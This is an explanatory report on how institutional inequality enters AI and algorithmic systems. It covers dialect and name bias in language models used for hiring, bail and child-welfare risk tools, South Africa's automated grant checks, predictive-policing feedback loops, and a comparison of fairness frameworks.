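Training on human ratings improved what the models said about African Americans when they were named, but not what the models associated with the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives linked to African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For adjectives linked to the dialect, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which is not a significant change. This compares only two models, but the result is consistent with the content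 of common rating datasets, which have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike.

Larger models were better at processing African American English but showed stronger hidden stereotypes. This resembles the difference between the heart-attack and hiring models in Suresh and Guttag's example. More text can help a model process a dialect, but if that text mocks the dialect's speakers, the model will also learn the mockery.

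### Older men and younger women

Guilbeault and colleagues studied stereotypes about age because, unlike most stereotypes, they can be compared with official figures. The US census shows no systematic difference in age between men and women in the workforce. But in the almost 1.4 million pictures and videos the researchers examined from sites such as YouTube, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, women looked younger than men. The gap was widest for occupations with high status and pay.

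On IMDb, where the researchers knew the true ages, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. Those pictures accurately reflect an industry that gives more attention to younger women. Google's pictures of salespeople, by contrast, distorted the workforce by showing men as older, although the census found that women in sales were older in every year the researchers checked.

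The researchers found the same pattern in nine language models. In June 2024 they asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, so nothing in the request justified the differences the model added.

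The researchers then asked the model to score résumés out of 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years that difference adds up to 1.2 points, which would matter only if an employer ranked closely matched applicants. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model did not favour men at every age.

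Models fill in missing details about patients in a similar way. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven open models by having them invent medical records for 20 diseases. In two versions of Llama 2, the ratio of men to women differed significantly from the expected ratio for 18 diseases, all except prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, which each affect only one sex. Llama 2 is an old model, and inventing a patient is different from judging a real one. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, warn that language models can reinforce racial stereotypes in heart care, but they rely on earlier research and do not test current models.

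### What changed in newer models

In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) offers better evidence on recent models. It tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using about 6,000 real job postings and pairs of fictional applicants. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

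| Model | Interview rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 (weaker evidence) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (weaker evidence) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini | No clear difference |

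GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. No later model did so. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while later models either favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku, or showed no clear difference.

Most pairs got the same answer for both applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, and this difference of 510 pairs is the 2.12-point gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in later training reversed the gap, but they did not test this. They also tested only one model from 2023, so they cannot show that its whole generation favoured white names. Two Llama models released four months apart in 2024 differ by almost three points, so a model's release date is a poor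 predictor of its behaviour.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. All five estimated average salaries 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for men than for women. Differences by race were less consistent.

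The versions differed in their descriptions of the candidate as well as in names and pronouns. A woman might be called "understanding" and a man "technical", because people often describe women and men in such terms. On 300 résumés, the researchers varied these descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. The masculine descriptions raised the salary in every test. With the descriptions held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Deleting names would therefore leave much of the gap, as it would have with the résumés that Bohren and colleagues showed to hiring managers.

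Prejudice against dialect has also lasted longer than the preference for white names. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Even when shown one tweet at a time, all three models rated the dialect version as less articulate, with effect sizes of about 0.6 to 0.7. The effect on ratings of determination was negligible.

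When the models received both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants, most gaps grew. In DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by about half, although the increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama. Some of the difference may reflect formality, since paid workers wrote the standard versions and may have tidied them up. Formality could more easily explain lower ratings for sophistication than for intelligence.

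Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names of the 14 models in the hiring study, yet it rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent than their standard English versions. A test that changes only names would miss this. Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct it by training the model to give each dialect tweet the same score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others. Results were also mixed when the model compared the two versions side by side. The three models in the dialect study date from 2024, so the study does not show whether the most capable models of late 2026 have the same prejudice.

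### Whether artificial prompts matter

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are constructed. Courts do not decide murder cases from tweets, and few employers rely on a one-word answer about a made-up applicant. However, the researchers point out that some companies already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts. A more serious problem is that small changes to a prompt can change the result. Keita and colleagues cite research on hiring emails in which acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the request.

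Gaps in how a language model treats different groups can grow when the test becomes more realistic. In a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the hiring process. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An artificial test can therefore show that a model responds to a name or a dialect, but it does not reliably predict how much that will matter in a particular company, or even which group will benefit.

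An employer can check for bias by testing the system it plans to use on pairs of applications that differ in only one respect, with the employer's own instructions, job postings and cut-off. Some pairs should differ in name and others in wording or dialect, and the employer should check each output it requests, such as a score, a ranking or a salary.

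## How use inside institutions changes outcomes and feeds back into the data

Testing a hiring system on paired applications shows an employer how the software scores them, but not how recruiters will use the scores. Recruiters may follow some and ignore others. Suresh and Guttag use h for this step, which turns a prediction into a decision. Two agencies can have equally accurate scores and still treat people differently. Their decisions then enter the records used to train the next model.

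### One recommendation, many Kentucky judges

Kentucky's courts have used a points system to assess defendants since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013, which had twelve questions. For example, a pending case added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the risk level but not the score.

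In the months before June 2011, about 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. A new law then recommended no money bail for anyone at those two levels. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and judges could still decide as they wished.

Many judges did not follow the recommendation. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose four points, from 63 to 67 percent.

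In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used about 142,000 cases to study how a law introducing algorithmic bail recommendations affected Black and white defendants. Albright compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. The recommendation increased the share of decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups about equally at these risk levels.

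If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to face money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which could explain part of the change. Albright estimates that judges already considered it in about 81 percent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the estimated effect for defendants near the high-risk cut-off from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

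Judges already knew the risk levels, so Albright thinks the recommendation changed their incentives. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may blame a judge if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A recommendation from the legislature shifts some of the blame away from the judge.

Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. Black people make up less than 5 percent of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30 percent in a handful. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform first, had found a similar pattern.

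This fits poorly with a simpler explanation Stevenson gave The Intercept (2020), that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Some judges may have done so, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political protection in more racially mixed places. The evidence for this is indirect, and the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for whether a county is rural.

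### Allegheny County's call screeners

In Allegheny County, child welfare staff who disagreed with a screening tool's scores reduced its racial effect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the staff's decisions with those the tool would have produced on its own. The comparison assumes that the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, although it has never used the tool this way.

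After the researchers had written the paper, the county sent them better data, which corrected errors in how the files identified children and active cases. They repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the corrected figures for reports that staff could choose whether to investigate:

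| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, only children flagged for investigation by default | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Staff therefore kept the gap well below what the tool alone would have produced with either cut-off, but it was nearly the same as before the county adopted the tool. These figures don't show that the tool helped staff narrow the gap. They are raw rates, though, and the studies that the county cites found larger reductions.

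The correction reversed one result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff were right for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define here because the tool predicts removal from home, and an investigation can itself lead to removal.

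The researchers also watched and interviewed staff, who considered the whole report and allowed for the tool's limits. GroupLens' blog post on the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. This worker thought a prison term from ten years ago was no longer relevant. The tool counted criminal history, so ignoring old records reduced the influence of past policing.

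### Why the results point in opposite directions

Some of the narrowing in Allegheny County could have happened without any attention to race. Suppose staff investigate a share a of the children whom the tool recommends for investigation and a share b of the others, and that both shares are the same for Black and white children. Then:

gap in decisions = (a − b) × gap in recommendations

If staff went against a third of the recommendations of each kind, a would be two-thirds and b one-third, and the gap would fall from 17.9 points to 6.0, slightly below the real figure. So we can't tell from the overall rates whether staff corrected for biased records or just disagreed with the tool often. The interviews support the first explanation, but staff may not have known that their choices narrowed the gap.

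In Kentucky, the gap grew from 3.3 to 9.3 points. Judges who departed from the recommendation equally often for both groups could not have widened it, because a − b is never more than one. Their departures must therefore have differed by race, whether within courts or between them.

The decisions also carried different risks for the people who made them. Elected judges in Kentucky could lose votes over a mistake if they followed the recommendation to be more lenient. Allegheny's tool labelled 58 percent of children high-risk, so following it would have meant more investigations than staff thought necessary. Allegheny staff in a single office also handled reports about both Black and white families, while most of the difference in Kentucky arose between courts serving different populations.

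### What happens when staff can see a score

Unlike those two studies, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomized access to a risk score, in a trial covering 4,681 children at another US child protection agency. Teams could consult the score for randomly chosen families and worked without it for the others. The score, from 1 to 20, rated the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years.

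Without the score, staff were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children at the same level, but the rates were similar when staff had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The result suggests that a score can reduce needless investigations of Black families, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

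Children in families whose scores staff could consult also had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The reduction in a broader index of harm was statistically significant. The estimated differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but chance could explain these reductions. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers traced to an error in their use of statistical software. The study belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool.

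Staff investigated no more families in total and no more children with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. But more of their investigations went to children who later suffered harm. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, staff didn't have to search through family histories and could focus more on the current allegation.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of such discussions, recorded during another trial in Douglas County, Colorado. The transcripts cover 207 reports, and the teams could see a score for some of them. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they said the tool relied too much on history or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which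 a high score changed a decision.

The county had only recently introduced the tool, so staff may have used it differently later. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that the decisions of less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Scores may therefore affect decisions more as experienced staff leave, even if the software and rules stay the same. An agency that relies on staff to correct a model's errors would need to repeat studies like Cheng and colleagues' as its workforce changes.

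### South Africa's automated grant checks

Staff can correct a bad decision only if they have the authority and people can reach them. South Africa limited both when it automated the checks for its Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes the system and the court case about it.

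The government launched the grant in May 2020. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and in many cases the automated decision was final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. It relied on rules more than prediction, but it had a familiar problem with proxies. One test for income was whether any money had arrived in the applicant's bank account, so a loan, or money received on another person's behalf, could count as income.

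The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, less than a third of the government's estimated target group of about 18.3 million. Some former recipients may have found work or stopped applying, so the fall does not measure how many people were wrongly refused. But it is too large to dismiss as a few technical errors, and it allowed the government to cut the grant's budget by billions of rand.

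In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began a court case. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 25 August 2026.

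People whom the system refused could appeal only online, so anyone who struggled to apply faced the same obstacle again. Unequal access to appeals can create inequality even when a system makes equally many mistakes in every group:

lasting errors = wrongful refusals × (1 − share overturned)

Suppose a city and a rural district each have 100,000 eligible people, and the system wrongly refuses 10,000 in each place. If appeals correct 70 percent of the mistakes in the city and 20 percent in the rural district, 3,000 people in the city and 8,000 in the rural district still go without the grant. An audit of only the first decisions would show the same rate of wrongful refusals in both places.

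*The ghost in the bureaucracy* (Moloto, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece, argues that ministers remain responsible for such failures and cannot blame the software. It cites research from a Wits University centre, which warns that automating a service without capable institutions behind it automates inequality. Hiring people to hear appeals would use some of the money automation saves, but it would give the agency a record of which checks most often go wrong.

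### Moving a model somewhere else

A model can also perform differently in a place with fewer staff or different patients. Suppose a hospital's model flags 90 percent of people who have an illness and 10 percent of people who don't. A clinic with few staff, where the illness is less common, adopts the same model. Each place sees 1,000 patients.

| | Original hospital | New clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 200 | 50 |
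| Patients flagged | 260 | 140 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 180 (69%) | 45 (32%) |
| Flagged patients whom staff can examine | 260 | 70 |
| Ill patients whom staff reach | 180 of 200 | about 23 of 50 |

The model has the same error rates in both places. But fewer than half of the clinic's sick patients get help, because most flags are false alarms and staff can examine only half of the people flagged.

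Error rates may also change in practice. Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, cite a test of dermatology models whose performance differed fairly little between groups of patients in the original setting, but much more at a remote-consultation clinic in Colombia. They also describe models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on clues about where and how each image was made, and so could fail at a new hospital. They conclude that fairness may depend on the combination of a model and its surroundings. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it does not show how often moving a model to a new setting widens such gaps.

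Local services can change the outcome that a model predicts. Kentucky's score added 2 points for defendants who could not show a settled local address. The Intercept quotes the Kentucky site manager of the Bail Project, a charity, as saying that its homeless clients return to court when the charity helps them. A score based on data from places without such help would overstate the risk of missing court where help exists.

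Staffing may affect fairness as well as capacity. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the tool improved equity more when larger teams used it. An agency where one person screens calls alone should not expect the same benefit, and may not notice if it is missing. In a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI, cited by Tinco Aliaga and colleagues, 84 percent of the frameworks covered planning, 24 percent covered continuous improvement, and none explained when to withdraw a tool.

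### How patrols can follow past patrols

Decisions also shape the data a system later learns from. Because more patrols produce more records, a model may keep sending officers to the areas they already patrol most. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop with a simple mathematical model.

In a simple model, a police department has one officer to patrol two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour. An area's chance of getting the next patrol therefore equals its share of the balls.

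Suppose the areas have equal crime rates and start with one ball each. If the first discovery is in A, that area then has two of the three balls, and its chance of getting the next patrol rises from a half to two-thirds. Later discoveries don't tend to move the share back towards a half, because an area that gets 60 percent of patrols will produce about 60 percent of the discoveries. This seems to confirm that it needs 60 percent of patrols.

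In the long run, A's share settles at a random value drawn from the distribution

Beta(n_A, n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball each, every split is equally likely, from no patrols in A to all of them. With 600 balls for A and 400 for B, A's share will usually settle between 57 and 63 percent. The second case is closer to a real police force with years of records. If officers recorded more crime in A only because they used to patrol it more, the system will preserve that imbalance indefinitely. A department that chose the area by tossing a fair coin each day would learn that the crime rates are equal.

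Now suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance in B. Each ball for B then produces new balls 1.1 times as fast as each ball for A, so B's share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although dividing them in proportion to crime would give it only 52 percent.

The imbalance can take a very long time to develop. If each area starts with 10 balls, a calculation that ignores chance shows B receiving two-thirds of the patrols only after about 30,000 recorded incidents. The imbalance grows faster if the system discards old records, because recent patrols then account for more of the remaining data.

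### Residents' reports and a correction

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the model. In the long run, A's share of patrols, x, satisfies

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r r_A = 0

Here w_r is the weight the system gives to residents' reports, and w_d = 1 − w_r is the weight it gives to officers' discoveries. The reporting rates in the two areas are r_A and r_B, and the discovery rates are d_A and d_B. R stands for w_r(r_A + r_B) and Δ for w_d(d_B − d_A). If both kinds of record reflect true crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the formula gives these results:

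| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10 percent | 62% |
| 50 percent | 54% |
| 100 percent | 52%, in proportion to crime |

Even a small weight on residents' reports prevents the extreme outcome in this example, though some error remains. This result depends on residents in both areas reporting crime equally reliably. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If people in one area distrust the police and report less, their area will look safer than it is. Reports may also help little with drug offences, which police usually discover themselves.

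The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover, and to discard more where patrols are frequent. If the officer goes to A 90 percent of the time, the department keeps only 10 percent of the incidents discovered there and 90 percent of those discovered in B. For a share of patrols p in A, the expected numbers of records kept are:

A: p × d_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × d_B × p

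The terms in p are the same on both lines, so the kept records are proportional to the discovery rates. The department keeps every report from residents at full weight, since patrols do not produce these reports. Instead of dropping some discovered incidents, it could keep them all and give less weight to those from places where patrols are frequent.

This correction changes only the input data, so a department can apply it without access to the vendor's code. But the department needs to record how it learned of each incident and how likely it was to send an officer there. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime equally well everywhere. If they stop and search people more readily in A, the discovery rate there will be too high, and the corrected system will still send A too many patrols.

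### Oakland and Los Angeles

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated a feedback loop in Oakland, California, using PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in an area r at time t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_r is the area's background rate, the sum covers past incidents at times t_i, θ is the strength of the aftershocks and ω is how fast they fade. The only data it uses are the places and times of recorded incidents.

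Lum and Isaac ran the program on police records from Oakland to see where it would send officers to look for drug crime. For comparison, they used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. When they simulated officers adding the drug crimes they found to the records, the program kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

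Ensign and colleagues reused these data in their own simulations and give figures for three areas:

| Area | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. When the researchers paired the first area with each of the others, the urn model eventually sent all patrols to the first area. If patrols had been proportional to estimated drug use, that area would have received 57 percent of them when paired with the second area and 61 percent when paired with the third. PredPol's predictions varied widely from one simulation to the next. With the correction, they were close to proportional to drug use on average but remained noisy.

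The Oakland work shows that the software can produce a feedback loop under plausible conditions, but not that this happened in a real police force. Drug use is also an imperfect standard for policing, since police may care more about street dealing or violence, which could be concentrated elsewhere.

In a randomised trial of real patrols in Los Angeles, P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues compared policing guided by an algorithm with policing guided by the department's own analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Brantingham co-wrote the paper that introduced PredPol's method, so the evaluation was not independent, but randomisation makes the comparison stronger than a simulation for the question it addresses.

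The Los Angeles trial tested whether the algorithm made arrests more unequal than existing practice did. If analysts and software both relied on records of past policing, both could send officers to the same over-policed places, and the trial would find no difference between them. Alternating between the two methods also makes a feedback loop hard to detect, because incidents from both kinds of patrol enter the same records. The findings of the Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial can therefore both be correct. The trial is more relevant to a police chief choosing between analysts and an algorithm, but checking whether the records exaggerate crime in some neighborhoods requires a measure that does not come from patrols.

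Researchers have recently found similar problems outside policing. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues describe evidence that language models trained indiscriminately on other models' output gradually lose information about the original data, especially about rare cases. They argue that this puts underrepresented groups at particular risk. If so, the machine-generated imitations of African American English in web collections could slowly replace examples from people who actually speak it.

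Grimon and Mills show why outside measurements matter when a system affects its own records. Child protection agencies often judge their work by whether anyone reports a family again. In the trial, the total number of repeat reports did not change significantly. Repeat reports from police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6 percent, but chance could explain either change. An agency with only these figures might have concluded that the score made no difference, because the improvement appeared in hospital records, which the agency's staff did not create.

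## What life-cycle fairness frameworks name and what they leave out

Researchers have published frameworks that list the ways unfairness can enter a computer system, so that teams can check their projects against the list. A team that relies on such a list will probably miss problems that aren't on it, so it matters which routes from institutional inequality into AI systems these frameworks include, and at what stage.

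### From three kinds of bias to seven sources of harm

In an influential early framework from 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. On this definition, an outcome counts as bias only if it is both unfair and part of a pattern.

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. A lender passes it on by training a model on the decisions of prejudiced managers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from forcing human judgments into a form that a computer can process. An application form with room for only one employer, for example, puts people with two part-time jobs at a disadvantage. Emergent bias appears only in use, as when a rural branch adopts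 a score designed for city borrowers.

Twenty-five years later, Suresh and Guttag listed seven sources of harm in machine learning specifically. The loan example and notation used throughout the earlier discussion are theirs.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model | Models of word meaning link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
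| Representation bias | The data contain too few cases of some kind | About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 1 percent from China |
| Measurement bias | Features or labels are poor proxies, or are less accurate for some groups | A company monitors one factory more closely and so records more errors there |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | A general language tool misreads the emojis and hashtags of young people in Chicago |
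| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen the gaps between groups | Some methods of protecting privacy or shrinking a model reduce the influence of rare cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the people the system will meet | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 percent of two common sets of test photographs |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | Courts use a score that predicts reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence |

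Suresh and Guttag wrote the list because they disliked the common explanation that "data is biased", which treats data as a fixed object and hides the choices that produced it. They knew of other ways to organise the subject, including a survey with a separate category for institutional bias, but they organised the list by project stage to show where each harm arises. The categories overlap, and the paper deliberately omits a table of remedies because one might suggest that a complete set of solutions exists.

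The main practical benefit is that a team can match the remedy to the fault, as with the heart-attack and hiring models. For instance, if a symptom means different things in women and men, a model may need to treat the two groups differently, and a technique that makes predictions independent of sex would probably not help. The vocabulary also lets a regulator or an affected person ask about a particular step instead of whether the system is biased.

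### Where institutions appear in the seven sources

In Suresh and Guttag's notation, historical bias is a problem with the distribution of X and Y, the true features and outcomes, across the whole population. The notation has separate functions for sampling, measurement, training, evaluation and use, but none for the process that produced the inequalities in X and Y.

Suresh and Guttag's main example has the same gap. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and are learned from large collections of text. Researchers found that embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflect that decade's stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities. The example includes no employer or school whose rules a reader might want to change. Suresh and Guttag do write that recognising historical bias requires knowledge of how discrimination has worked in the field in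 question, but the formal version of their framework starts from the result of that discrimination.

A notation that included institutions would need another function, g:

(X, Y) next year = g(X, Y and d this year, institutions' rules)

Here d is the decision a person receives. For a borrower, g would include the interest rate on an earlier loan and the hiring practices of local employers. Suresh and Guttag's diagram of the life cycle shows decisions changing the world that the next data come from, and they mention a feedback loop in their factory example, but their formal version ends with d.

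Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of preexisting bias is broader than Suresh and Guttag's historical bias. Suresh and Guttag suggest that the two might correspond when preexisting bias describes social stereotypes that datasets reflect. But Duke Power's diploma rule was an institutional practice that excluded Black workers, and it would have done so even if no dataset had contained a stereotype.

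The choice of target variable falls under measurement bias, which can arise when a team chooses labels as well as when it collects them. One example is a college that judges student success by grades alone. The category fits the hospital algorithm well but the tax audits less well, because the IRS could measure either kind of error perfectly and the choice between them would still matter. Measurement bias is a gap between the true outcome Y and its record Y′, so it assumes that somebody has already chosen the right Y.

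Suresh and Guttag's seven sources do not include the decision whether to build a system. The loan example starts with data collection, after the bank has decided to automate approvals. Suresh and Guttag hope that their framework will help people recognise when they cannot reduce a harm and should not deploy the system. But a team would then ask whether the system should exist only after finding a harm it could not reduce. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the purpose of Smart Check, and none of the seven sources covers that objection.

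Institutions come back into the framework at its last step, the function h, which turns a prediction into a decision. Deployment bias often arises because developers test a model as if it worked alone, although institutional structures and human decision-makers influence what happens after it makes a prediction. Suresh and Guttag suggest interpretable models and displays that show how uncertain a prediction is, which might help a caseworker who is unsure how far to trust a score. These would probably have done little to reduce the racial difference in Kentucky, where judges already knew the risk levels and most of the difference arose between judges serving different populations.

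An institution may have chosen the problem, picked the target and supplied the records before a judge or caseworker sees a score. A framework that introduces the institution only at this point makes it look like an obstacle to using the model properly, when it may have caused the unfairness at several earlier stages.

### Four frameworks compared

In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) start earlier, with a viability assessment in which an organisation asks whether a model would improve on its current way of making decisions. The second of their seven stages, problem formulation, includes choosing the target, the acceptable inputs and the people the model will make predictions about. For example, a school system that wants to prevent dropping out could score pupils in the seventh, ninth or eleventh grade, but if it waits until the eleventh,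 it will miss everyone who has already left.

The table below shows whether four frameworks, including the one Schwartz and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cover the routes described in earlier sections. "Named" means the framework has a category or stage for the route. "Partly" means it covers the route under a broader heading or only as an example. Some of these classifications are debatable, especially those for Friedman and Nissenbaum, who were not writing about models trained on institutional records.

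| Route | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Suresh and Guttag | NIST | Black and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Absent | Absent | Named | Named |
| Target variable | Partly | Partly | Partly | Named |
| Who appears in the records | Partly | Named | Named | Named |
| Labels that record attention | Partly | Named | Named | Named |
| Accurate data about unequal conditions | Named | Named | Named | Partly |
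| Use inside institutions | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Feedback loops | Absent | Partly | Named | Partly |

Black and colleagues cover problem framing better than Suresh and Guttag but say less about inequities reflected in accurate data. This is because their framework treats each stage as a set of choices that a team makes, and a bank's team does not choose how poor its applicants are. Black and colleagues mention differences in base rates only as one of several problems with training data.

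A framework can also have a category that doesn't fit a team's case. Suresh and Guttag define representation bias as having too few cases from part of the population. In Allegheny County, families who used public clinics had longer files than families who paid for private care. A team that checked only whether its data included enough poor families would have found plenty of them. Suresh and Guttag's closest example is a factory that a company monitors more closely than its others, which they classify as measurement bias.

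### What researchers study

Black and colleagues examined how much help researchers had provided for each stage of a project. They searched eight conferences on machine learning, fairness and human-computer interaction for papers from about 2018 to 2022 with words such as "fairness" or "disparity" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added widely cited papers from elsewhere and ran separate searches for each stage. About 1,000 papers matched, but only about 300 dealt with a specific cause of unfairness at some stage.

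These papers concentrated on statistical modelling, especially ways to reduce unfairness in a model's predictions. Few traced unfairness to particular modelling choices. Black and colleagues found very little work on viability. For problem formulation, they found some influential case studies, including those on hospital spending and tax audits, but few tools that a team could use. They found no technique for correcting the biases that arise when people and models make decisions together. They suspect that researchers neglect the early stages because those stages offer less room for new mathematics.

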